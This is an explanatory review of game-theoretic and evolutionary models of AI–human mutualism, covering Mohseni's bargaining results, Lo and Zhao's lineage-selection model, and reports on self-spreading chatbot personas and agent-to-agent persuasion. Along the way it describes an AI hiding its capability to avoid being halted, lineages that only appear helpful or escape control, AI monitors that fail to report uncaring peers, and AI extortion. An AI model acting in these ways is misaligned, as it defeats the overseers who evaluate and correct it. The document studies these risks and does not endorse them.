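Here *ρ* is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, *g* is how fully the AI achieves its goal, and *c* is the weight people give to control. If *g* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2, raising the chance of correction from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the minimum from 0.29 to 0.67, because the AI has more to lose by accepting better oversight. The minimum does not depend on the AI having insatiable goals, and it does not grow with the AI's capability.

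### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

The model so far treats each bargain separately, but people might agree to let AI develop further because the present terms are good. Political scientists explain some wars by a commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining power may attack while it still can.

Suppose people have a payoff of 0.80 and could halt the AI's development. If they let it continue, the AI could produce 30 times as much and still leave them with 0.90. But once it was stronger, it could leave them with as little as 0.33. People who foresee this will halt development, and both sides will miss an outcome they prefer. A promise of 0.90 would solve the problem only if something would make the AI keep it later.

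A little care may not solve the problem either. In one of Mohseni's examples, when the AI had no care, people halted development in 65% of the later situations tested even though both sides could have gained by continuing. When the AI had a care of 0.8, this rose to 86%, because the more caring AI gave people better terms at the start and they had more to lose by continuing. These halts disappeared only once its care passed about 0.995.

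*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between countries, namely how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not "trample" them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Restraint looks hard to make credible if the adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, and easier if they are unsure. Uncertainty might reassure people about an AI too, but it would make it harder to know when to halt one.

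Mohseni shows that a rule of halting any highly capable AI can make this worse, because it gives the AI a reason to hide its ability. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators detect 30% of attempts to hide, hiding has an expected benefit of 7, so it is worthwhile if its other drawbacks amount to less than that. An aligned AI that valued continuing would have the same incentive, so hiding would not show that an AI was misaligned. The result also requires highly capable AI to be rare enough that people let systems that seem weak continue.

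Mohseni therefore recommends building devices that bind AI to future terms while people still have leverage. If people waited, the terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might be able to outthink whoever enforced them.

### Which people would the AI pay?

An AI could depend heavily on human work without paying much for it. If several identical groups can each supply what it needs, it can buy from whichever asks for the least. The groups then undercut one another until the seller gets no more than it would without an agreement.

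A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chip production, can bargain for more. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's supplies. This elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population needs a care level of 0.81 to stay above its own baseline when independence is only 0.5. This gap arises because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's values for both, the majority would need no care at an independence of 0.5.

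Control of computing can thus preserve human leverage while leaving most people worse off than before AI. Whether they share in the benefit depends on how the elite treats them.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves what follows at each level of independence and bargaining power, but does not prove that AI will become more independent or gain bargaining power. The argument assumes that greater capability will:

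- make AI more independent of people
- shrink the costs people can impose relative to what AI can produce
- increase AI's bargaining power
- increase what people lose if bargaining fails.

The claim that the care required approaches 1 also assumes insatiable goals, but the result that mutual benefit without care becomes impossible past a certain level of independence doesn't need that assumption.

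The model also simplifies what people provide by assuming that the AI gets all the help it can use once they receive *x̄*, and none below that. If the AI's need for help fell gradually, or it came to rely on a few thousand technicians instead of a whole society, the average share for humanity would be a poor guide to what most people received. The choice of bargaining formula seems to matter less at high independence. When Mohseni tried two others, the median care required was still about 0.96 where independence was above 0.8.

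These results treat AI as a single party, and Mohseni has a separate result on whether less caring variants would spread.

### Comparative advantage

People might keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines an amount of computing power that could do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an electrical engineer. A human doctor could do only $200 worth of medical work. Hiring the human still makes sense, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up the more valuable engineering.

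In a later clarification, Smith says this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. It requires some limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of chips. If more energy were enough to make more computing power, starving people to run more AI might be profitable. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they were still displaced once other uses of urban land and human time became more profitable. Smith therefore supports limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

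Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so *θ* is less than 1. If the AI doesn't care about people, mutual benefit requires people to add more than the share they need. At an independence of 0.9, people add a tenth of what the AI could produce, but in the worked example they need a quarter of the resources.

Keeping a job may not be enough to keep this leverage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. Restrepo thinks much human work may never be automated because it isn't essential to growth (Fortune, 2026). People in those jobs might be paid well if computing stayed valuable, but they could hardly stop growth by refusing to work.

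### Growth that makes people cheap to keep

A share of the economy that falls towards zero can still be a large amount if the economy grows fast enough. In the model, growth that makes resources more productive in human hands reduces the share people need. Raising *s* from 4 to 100 would lower *x_h* from 0.25 to 0.01. The AI would still have to give people 0.1 to keep them working, so mutual benefit would remain possible until the AI's independence reached 0.9 instead of 0.75, which is still short of full independence.

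*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI would not spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. An AI that collected all the Sun's light would give up about 0.000000045% of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. This is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he does not hand over just because he can afford it.

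The argument is convincing for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. But if that fraction were all that people needed, the minimum care required of an AI with a capability of 100 would be less than one ten-millionth. An AI that cared about people even slightly might then leave them enough.

Whether slight care remains enough depends on whether the AI's use for resources grows faster than people's needs shrink. If *s* and *κ* stayed equal as they rose, the care required would stay at about 0.73 even if the AI had all the bargaining power. Mohseni accepts that growth is therefore an objection to the premise of insatiable goals. But people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce these needs only so far.

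### Would an independent AI have a reason to harm people?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier but also less important. Few people today see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their goals, though more might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

People harm wild animals that don't threaten them, for example by clearing forests, but Barnett expects AI to treat people better for three reasons. People can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might protect weaker agents because they expect stronger AI to overtake them one day. And people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep a place in an AI economy.

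*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* likewise argues that misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because agents with conflicting goals have often avoided catastrophe. But many of the weaker parties in history could offer something or fight back, and an outcome short of catastrophe can still be worse than no contact.

Mohseni agrees that the end of mutualism would leave people at their baseline if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything they had. Otherwise, the AI could make them worse off by outbidding them for land and energy, even without attacking them.

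A critic in the discussion below Barnett's post argues that negotiation could turn into extortion. An AI might demand money in return for not starting a pandemic, and people would be better off paying. As AI came to have less to lose from conflict and people had less to offer, the terms would get worse for people. Mohseni's model predicts something close to this as *γ* falls and *θ* rises.

Barnett replies that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy larger. This claim uses the no-interaction baseline, and Barnett acknowledges not having fully defended it. A larger economy makes that outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the economy grew from 100 units, all belonging to people, to 1,000 with AI, and people would have 40 if bargaining failed. They would do better to accept 50 than to refuse, even though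 50 is half of what they had before AI.

### Law in place of care

Barnett also proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI about as capable as a person that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could then buy materials openly instead of stealing them and risking shutdown. Having a legal option would give it less reason to deceive people. Chakraborty (2026) similarly proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*.

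The critic objects that an AI allowed to own property would still look for ways to break other rules whenever doing so would get it more paperclips. Most people follow social norms partly because they care about them, and a legal system would be harder to maintain if its police and judges were all looking for chances to cheat.

Another commenter replies that companies and states can be ruthless too, yet institutions often make them behave well. This is good evidence that law can work without shared values. But companies also lobby to weaken the rules that bind them, and the people who run them need a habitable planet like everyone else.

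In Mohseni's model, legal rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the law. As the AI's need for people disappears, so does its gain from trading with them. Penalties can replace that gain if they remain large relative to what the AI can produce and someone can still impose them. If another AI enforced them, people would depend on that AI caring about them. If developers instead built the law into the AI as a constraint it could not remove, they would have solved part of the alignment problem.

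## A selection model of when helpful AI lineages lose ground

Even if an AI cared enough about people to leave them what they need, variants that cared less might spread faster. Lo and Zhao study a version of this problem in their November 2026 preprint. In their model, which has no bargaining, AI lineages compete to copy themselves. Helping people uses resources that could have gone toward making more copies, but people can affect which copies survive.

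### Helping people as insurance

Each copy in the model uses a fixed amount of computing power. Copies in a lineage inherit the same probability of helping people. If that probability is 0.2, about a fifth of them help in each cycle of training and deployment, and the others spend everything they earn on making more copies. A cycle lasts about three months to a year.

In most cycles, helping slows a lineage's growth without benefiting it. But a lineage's copies share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single failure can disable them all. People then choose which copies to restore. If they choose the ones that helped, a lineage with some helpful copies can survive a failure that would wipe out a lineage with none.

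Suppose five lineages start with 1,000 copies each and go through 50 cycles, and a failure occurs in one of those cycles. In a normal cycle, a copy that doesn't help leaves one successor, and a copy that helps leaves 0.9 on average. After the failure, people restore every copy that helped and none of the others.

| Share of copies that help in each cycle | Copies left after 50 cycles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
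| 0.1 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 6 |

All five lineages shrink with these numbers, but their ranking would be the same if every copy left more successors in normal cycles. The lineage that helps a fifth of the time does best. Over the 50 cycles, a copy that never helps leaves an average of 0.98 successors per cycle, compared with 0.90 for one that always helps, yet the lineage that never helps dies out. Growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so a single cycle with no survivors ends the lineage regardless of its earlier growth.

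The model assumes that people judge copies one at a time. When a flaw in shared weights disables a whole lineage, people might instead restore all or none of it. If they restored every lineage that had helped often enough, selection would favour lineages that only just met that standard.

### Why helping everyone is not enough

People who benefit from AI may become better at supporting it, but this does not by itself favour the lineages that provide the benefit. Suppose two lineages have 100 copies each, and one provides health services that keep more people at work maintaining the power supply. Every copy in both lineages can then leave 20% more successors. But providing the services reduces the helpful lineage's successors by a tenth, so it grows by 8% per cycle while the other grows by 20%.

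After ten cycles, the helpful lineage has 216 copies and the other has 619. The helpful lineage is larger than it would have been if nobody had provided the services, but its share of all copies has fallen from half to about a quarter.

Lo and Zhao prove that if people support helpful and unhelpful AI copies equally, selection favours copies that give no help, however much people gain from help. So AI's dependence on people isn't enough to keep it helpful. People also have to give more support to helpful copies, much as soybeans give less to nodules that supply no nitrogen.

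### How much help selection favours

The model gives the exact share of helpful behaviour that maximises a lineage's long-run growth rate. Some of its symbols have different meanings from those in the bargaining model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that a cycle brings a failure |
| *c* | The fraction of its successors that a copy gives up by helping in a normal cycle |
| *s* | Targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore a copy that helped; the chance that they restore one that didn't is 1 − *s* |
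| *r* | 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two chances |
| *h_H* | The successors a copy gains after a failure if people restore it |
| *h_A* | The successors a copy leaves after a failure without people's help |

If people provide only restoration, and no rewards in normal cycles, the favoured share is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h_A*/*h_H*)/*r*

The formula applies when *s* is more than one half. A result below 0 means selection favours no help, and a result above 1 means it favours constant help.

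The term *p*/*c* is the value of helping as insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes little from the lineage. The next term subtracts the protection unhelpful copies get when people restore them by mistake. The last term subtracts the protection a lineage can give itself.

Suppose failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping costs a tenth of a copy's successors, so *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10.

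| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (*h_A*/*h_H*) | Favoured share of help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

With perfect targeting, selection stops favouring help once a lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what people can do for it. Losing people's support would still badly harm the lineage at that point, so help disappears well before dependence does. The same happened in Mohseni's bargaining model, though for a different reason.

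People's mistakes matter as much, because selection favours help only if people choose correctly more than about 86% of the time, even when a lineage cannot restore itself.

People could get more help by rewarding it in normal cycles too, for example with money or computing power. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Selection favours constant help if *rB* is at least *c*. In the example, the reward must be at least 10% with perfect targeting, or 12.5% with an accuracy of 0.9. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping a relative if the benefit, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost.

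Unlike restoration, such a reward works even when failures are rare or a lineage can restore itself. But people must still be able to offer something the AI can use.

### When a lineage can restore itself

In the table, help declines gradually as self-restoration improves, provided a lineage gains the ability to recover without investing in it, perhaps because new hardware is more reliable. The result is different if a lineage has to invest in that ability, because helping people and investing in backups are then two ways to protect against the same loss.

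If *h_H* is 1 and targeting is perfect, a lineage gains 0.1 successors per copy after a failure for every 1% of its earnings that it spends on helping people. If spending 1% on its own backups would gain it 0.09, selection favours helping a fifth of the time and investing nothing in backups. If backups would gain it 0.11, selection favours investing 2% of earnings in backups and never helping. The lineage spends 2% of its earnings on insurance in both cases, but in the second case none of that goes to people.

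A small improvement in technology can therefore remove the whole advantage of helping. People who watched only how much help they received would see no slow decline to warn them. The AI population would still take time to change, because lineages that invested in backups would have to outgrow the others.

Selection also depends on whether copies act independently. If all the copies in a lineage take the same action in each cycle, the lineage can't protect itself by having only some of them help. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either constant help or no help, apart from exact ties. With the same *p*, *c* and perfect targeting, it favours constant help only if self-restoration is below about 0.6% of human restoration. Above that level, it favours no help, whereas a lineage of independent copies would still help almost a fifth of the time.

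### More AI systems and the same number of people

Self-restoration can also become more important without becoming more effective. If people can restore only a limited number of copies, each copy's chance of being restored by them falls as the AI population grows.

Suppose people can provide 1,000 successors in total after a failure, and each copy would leave 0.1 successors on its own. With perfect targeting and the same *p* and *c*, the favoured share of help depends on the number of copies as follows.

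| Number of copies | Human restoration per copy (*h_H*) | *h_A*/*h_H* | Favoured share of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2,041 | 0.49 | 0.204 | 0 |

If the AI population can keep growing without people, its numbers eventually stay above the level at which help stops being worthwhile. Otherwise, failures keep bringing its numbers back down, and selection may favour help again for a time.

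This dilution requires some self-restoration, because if *h_A* is zero, the ratio *h_A*/*h_H* stays at zero however thinly people spread their support. It also depends on the kind of support people give. Engineers can repair only so many machines in a day, but one software patch can restore any number of copies.

### Who would do the checking?

So far, the model has assumed that people know which copies helped. Finding out takes work, and people who leave it to others still benefit if AI becomes more helpful. Lo and Zhao therefore add two types of people to the model. Some check AI systems before supporting them, which lowers their own reproductive success, and the others support AI systems at random.

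If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, those who check always do worse than those who don't. The share who check falls towards zero, and selection then stops favouring helpful AI.

Checking can survive when checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already check. In the earlier example, with no self-restoration, at least 71% of people would have to check, even if they never made a mistake. The other 29% choose at random and are right half the time, so overall accuracy is about 86%, below which selection favours AI that gives no help. With fewer people checking, AI does not become more helpful, so those who check get nothing in return.

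Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, so it would disappear over human generations. Real people could give up checking much faster by copying their neighbours. But they could also pay an institution to check for everyone, as they do with food inspection, and punish those who ignored its findings. The model doesn't include such institutions, so it shows why people can't rely on individual choice to keep checking going, but not whether they would find an alternative.

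### Enough help for people to survive

Selection might favour some help, but less than people need. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that helpful actions raise the human population's growth rate and that other actions lower it. Both effects grow with the number of AI systems per person.

Suppose a helpful action does as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. If AI's influence could grow without limit, at least half of all actions would have to be helpful for people to survive. In the earlier example, selection favours making at most a fifth of actions helpful. People would then survive only if each helpful action did at least four times as much good as each unhelpful one did harm.

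If AI's influence has a limit, people's own growth can make up for some of the harm, so people can survive alongside AI that helps too rarely to benefit them. Suppose that at the limit, people's growth without AI would offset 40% of the harm done by an AI population that never helped. If a helpful action does as much good as a harmful one does harm, people survive as long as more than 30% of actions are helpful, but their population grows faster than it would without AI only if more than 50% are. Between 30% and 50%, people and AI coexist, but the AI is a parasite when people's fitness is compared with the no-interaction baseline.

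Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values to see how often the favoured share would be enough for people to survive. They assumed no rewards, no self-restoration and no limit on AI's influence. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of the combinations and enough for survival in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal earnings raised the second figure to 36.4%. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the values, so they are not estimates of humanity's chances.

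#### The same start with different endings

If a larger human population can restore more AI, helping humans becomes more worthwhile for AI as the human population grows, and more help lets that population grow. If the human population shrinks, helping becomes less worthwhile, and the loss of help can make the population shrink further.

Lo and Zhao simulated this 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of failures. The AI systems could partly restore themselves and keep growing without people. People needed a helpful share of 0.32. Selection would favour that share only once human restoration was about 5.8 times as large as self-restoration, and at the start the ratio was lower.

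In 52% of the runs, the favoured share passed 0.32 within ten human generations, and the human population then kept growing. In one such run, five failures in the first human generation held back the AI population, which gave people time to become numerous. In another run, only one failure struck in that generation, so the AI population grew faster, its harm overtook its help, and the human population declined towards zero.

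Failures therefore helped people in these runs by slowing AI down. This suggests that slowing AI's growth early could decide the outcome even if nothing else about AI changed. The 52% figure applies only to the values used in the simulation.

#### An AI population that cannot recover alone

The outcome is different if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, it can restore less of the AI population, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. AI's influence then shrinks, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that such an AI population cannot drive the human population to zero, provided that AI's influence has a limit and that people's capacity to restore the AI population falls to zero as their own numbers do.

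This protection does not make AI more helpful. Without self-restoration, selection favours the same share of help regardless of the number of people. In one simulation, that share stayed at 0.20 when people needed 0.32. The human population fell, the AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and then the AI population grew again.

The proof also gives no minimum size for the human population. In the model, a population can become arbitrarily small and still recover, but a real population of a few hundred might die out by chance. AI's complete dependence on people limits the harm it can do, much as a parasite's need for hosts can, but people could still suffer enormous losses.

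### Penalties and what follows them

As long as people act as breeders, they can influence which AI systems spread before failures occur, by refusing to deploy or copy those they judge unhelpful. Lo and Zhao ask what such penalties would favour if evaluators sometimes made mistakes and AI lineages could respond in ways other than helping.

In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of copies. Helping reduces a copy's number of successors by 10%, appearing helpful by 15%, and escaping from human control by 20%. A copy that appears helpful or escapes avoids the penalty entirely. The table gives each type's number of successors relative to that of an unpenalized copy that does none of these.

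| Successors lost when evaluators judge a copy unhelpful | Unhelpful | Helpful | Only appears helpful | Escapes | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Unhelpful |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Only appears helpful |

Selection favours genuine help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of helping, and a stronger one does too much damage to the helpful copies that evaluators misjudge. Lo and Zhao's formulas also imply that better evaluation would solve much of this problem. If evaluators misjudged 5% of copies instead of 10%, any penalty above about 11% would favour genuine help. Chakraborty's simulations of a different model likewise suggest that both too little and too much governance can damage the relationship.

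#### Keeping the ability to say no

People can penalize AI systems only if they can manage without them. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao also treat this ability as insurance, because it protects people when AI fails but makes them less productive the rest of the time. In their model, selection favours keeping some people independent, and their share equals the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation divided by the productivity lost through independence.

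If that chance is 6% and independence lowers people's reproductive success by 30%, selection favours keeping 20% of people independent. Suppose a fully independent population could halve an unhelpful lineage's successors, and this power shrinks in proportion to the share of people who are independent. With 20% independent, the largest penalty would be 10%, too little to offset the 20% of successors a lineage loses by helping. More reliable AI would weaken people's control, because selection would preserve less independence.

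#### When control ends

Control can make helpful lineages common without making help advantageous after the control ends. Suppose people stop penalizing unhelpful systems and support all systems equally. If helping reduces a lineage's fitness by 5% per AI cycle, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the ratio of a lineage that always helps to one that never does would fall to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation. A helpful lineage that began with a lead of 1,000 to 1 would lead by about 77 to 1 after one generation and 6 to 1 after two. After three, the unhelpful lineage would be more than twice as large.

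The decline is slower if people keep favouring helpful copies after a failure. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. The average helpful share in the first human generation after control ended was at least 0.87, although selection would eventually bring it down to 0.48, 0.38 or 0.20. Getting close to these levels typically took 600 to 2,200 AI cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year.

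People might therefore see decades of good behaviour and conclude that AI would stay helpful without control, even though selection was already favouring less helpful lineages. But if no completely unhelpful lineage survived the period of control, selection could only favour the least helpful lineage left, unless a new variant appeared.

### What the model leaves out

These long delays are also a problem for the model. Most of Lo and Zhao's results, including the simulation in which people did well 52% of the time, assume that the AI population is always at the favoured share. If adjustment took centuries, the human population, the technology and the cost of helping would all have changed before the AI population reached that share. Developers could also replace every system in use long before then.

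Nobody has measured the main quantities. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that match the model's definition, in which a failure destroys every copy that nobody restores. The value of *p*/*c* also depends on the length of a cycle. A failure probability of about 8% per year is about 2% per quarter. If helping reduces a copy's successors by a tenth in every cycle, *p*/*c* is 0.8 with yearly cycles and 0.2 with quarterly ones. The formula is better evidence of what makes help more or less likely than of how much help to expect.

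Lo and Zhao also assume AI's effect on people rather than deriving it from work, food, health or the use of resources. They measure human success by the number of people, not by people's preferences.

The model describes an evolved shift, so it can't rule out a conditional switch. An AI that plans ahead could build its own backups before a failure and stop helping once it had them, even if the model predicted that helpful lineages would keep spreading.

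### When less caring variants spread

Mohseni has a simpler result about selection, with no failures and no insurance. AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves people a share *x_a*, and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect an uncaring variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources, so the expected sanction is *σq*. Uncaring variants spread if

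*σq* < *x_a*

Suppose caring variants leave people a quarter of the resources, and monitors remove half the resources of any uncaring variant they detect. If monitors detect 60% of uncaring variants, those variants lose 30% of their resources on average. That is more than the 25% that caring variants give up, so uncaring variants die out. If monitors detect only 40%, the average loss falls to 20%, and uncaring variants take over even if they were rare at first.

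In both models, helpful variants give something up, and people's response has to make up for it. In this example they give up a quarter of all resources, much more than the tenth of a copy's successors in Lo and Zhao's. If helping took a quarter of a copy's successors there too, and failures happened in 2% of cycles, insurance alone would favour a helpful share of no more than 0.08.

#### Monitors from the same population

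People may need AI to monitor AI, because they can't check everything themselves. If the monitors come from the population they monitor, some of them will be uncaring variants that don't report others. Mohseni assumes that detection then falls in proportion to the share of uncaring variants, *z*, from a starting level of *q*₀. This creates a tipping point at

*z* = 1 − *x_a*/(*σq*₀)

With *x_a* at 0.25, *σ* at 0.5 and *q*₀ at 0.9, the tipping point is about 0.44.

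| Share of uncaring variants | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | What uncaring variants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.41 | Decline |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.27 | Decline |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Spread |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Spread |

Below the tipping point of 0.44, the uncaring share shrinks on its own, so the system's record could look excellent. If a sudden event, such as many developers adopting the same flawed model, pushed the share above 0.44, uncaring lineages would take over. The tipping point would fall if AI became better at avoiding detection. At a *q*₀ of 0.6, it would be only about 0.17.

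Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, so that detection doesn't have to fall as uncaring variants spread. But if a monitor from another company shares training data or methods with the systems it checks, it may not be independent enough to provide this benefit.

#### One caring AI among others

Mohseni shows why one AI that cared a great deal about people would not be enough to provide for them for long if AI systems grew by keeping resources. When one AI gives to people, every other AI that cares about them gets what it wants without giving anything. The most caring AI therefore gives first, and the less caring ones keep their resources and grow faster.

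Suppose people need a quarter of all output to stay at their baseline. Once the most caring AI systems control less than that share, they can't provide it even by giving away everything. The less caring ones may start to give when people's share falls low enough, but not enough to lift it above the baseline. In Mohseni's model, people's share eventually falls to the baseline or below if even one AI with resources cares too little. This result assumes no sanctions, which could stop that AI from growing.

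#### How much sooner mutual benefit ends

Mohseni also adds selection to the hypothetical path on which AI becomes more capable and more independent. At the start, 80% of the AI population has a care value of 0.99 or more, and 1% has a value of zero. The highly caring variants monitor the rest, but monitoring gets worse as capability rises.

| Speed of selection | AI's independence when people's average payoff falls below their baseline |
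|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Slow | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.54 |
| Fast | 0.36 |

With fast selection, a population that starts out overwhelmingly caring does little better for people than one with no care at all, which stops benefiting them at an independence of about 0.34. The speeds are arbitrary, so the table can't show when this would happen. Mutual benefit ends even sooner without sanctions, and lasts longer if monitoring stays as good as it was at the start.

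## What present AI systems show about each condition

A symbiont is more likely to keep helping its host if it spreads only when the host does well, if it needs what the host provides, and if the host rewards real help. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether each of these three conditions holds for AI, though much of it comes from a few unusual cases.

Most AI spreads because developers deploy it and customers pay for it, but chatbot personas, the characters a language model plays in conversation, sometimes spread by leading users to post text that recreates them.

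### Personas that spread through their users

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern on Reddit and a few other sites. A user, usually of OpenAI's GPT-4o, would announce that a chatbot had "awakened". The two would then post together about AI consciousness, AI rights and a mystical idea called the Spiral, until the chatbot was writing almost everything. Some posts contained "seeds", short prompts that bring out similar personas for other users. Others contained "spores", records that let a user recreate one particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

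Lopez gathered these cases by hand from "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts. This took about a month, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*. The cases are good evidence that the pattern exists, but they can't show how common it is, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and had no count of people who used the same chatbots without any such effect. The search also missed users who never posted and easily found those who posted constantly. Lopez saw few transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot introduced the theme.

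TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives Lopez's later estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but calls the number uncertain. ChatGPT alone has about 800 million weekly users, so 10,000 cases would be about one for every 80,000 users. NPR (2026) reports a much larger figure from OpenAI, which NPR could not verify, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. That figure doesn't measure the spread of these personas, because Lopez considers psychosis a related but distinct problem that occurs in only a minority of the cases.

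Lopez calls most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce users' false beliefs, but considers many of them benign. The reported effects range from preventing a suicide to causing one. A commenter on Lopez's post objects that users may be trying to help beings they believe are conscious, which would be misguided altruism. Lopez replies that a willing host can still have a parasite. That fits the biological definition, but showing harm would require comparing users with how they would have fared without the interaction, and Lopez's cases don't provide that comparison. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) studies when a chatbot would gain at its user's expense, but only in a simulation.

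#### Did the personas spread at all?

Similar models might produce similar personas independently, so many strangers could post about the same spirals without having caught the idea from one another. SMARTmania's Czech article *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* says that users can bring almost any model into such a state. One example is Google's small Gemma 3 4B, which can't have learned the pattern from the posts because its training data end in August 2024, before the wave began. Lopez also found users who were upset that other people had published what these users had taken to be their own private insights.

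The seeds show that one user can pass a persona to another, but not how many of the cases began that way. If most of them began independently, a theory of transmission would explain few of them.

### Predictions from the route of transmission

Douglas (2026) asks in *Persona Parasitology* what would follow if the personas really were parasites. On this account, the pattern of information that spreads can live in both models and people, and a persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it harmed people.

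Douglas applies the trade-off between harm and spread to four routes:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posts that reach other users | To be well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | To put the text online once | Can be very high |
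| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, because nothing about the route favours sparing people |

For the last two routes, the argument shows only that selection would not prevent harm. An author's illness does not make their manifesto more likely to enter a training set. Douglas suggests, however, that a user's public breakdown might help the persona spread by attracting attention to it.

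Douglas makes four predictions:

- Within about a year, distinct strains will appear that specialize in different routes.
- Behaviour that helps a pattern spread, such as calls for AI rights, will persist, while decoration such as spirals will change.
- If companies suppress the personas, versions that are harder to detect will appear within months.
- Cases will divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between. Douglas is least sure of this.

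Douglas also lists four ways the comparison could fail. Text can recombine much more freely than a parasite's genes. An AI may be able to reason about how to spread. Companies replace models within months, which could wipe out whole lineages of personas. People can also redesign the models and websites the personas depend on. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* expects these differences to matter more than the similarities, and doubts that the personas evolve in a Darwinian way.

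#### The test for late 2026

Douglas described findings that would count against the idea. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, with the same style and kinds of users, that would be evidence against strong selection. If single personas used several routes at once, that would suggest parasitology is less useful. Strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed rare, but Douglas accepts that parasitology would still have been a poor guide in that case.

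So far the evidence mostly goes against the prediction of distinct strains. SMARTmania's summary of an August 2026 report in *The Verge* describes the same vocabulary and the same goal across models and companies. Many of the accounts had almost no audience. Large numbers of them stopped posting after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although Lopez estimates that about half are still active. Știrile ProTV reports that newer models are more cautious about the Spiral but not immune to it.

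The drop after GPT-4o's removal fits Douglas's point about short-lived models better than it fits a parasite adapting to new hosts. Lopez's original cases also often combined seeds, spores, websites and manifestos, so they already counted against the idea by Douglas's second standard. But the test is incomplete, because the August reports mainly cover 2025 and don't compare older accounts with newer ones, so a few specialized strains could have gone unnoticed.

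### Ideas that pass between AI agents

A pattern that spread from one AI system to another would not need a healthy user, or any user. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this route with AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and act over many steps. The researchers had a language model write texts urging an agent to adopt a belief or take an action and then persuade other agents to do the same. They repeatedly selected the texts that spread best and had the model revise them.

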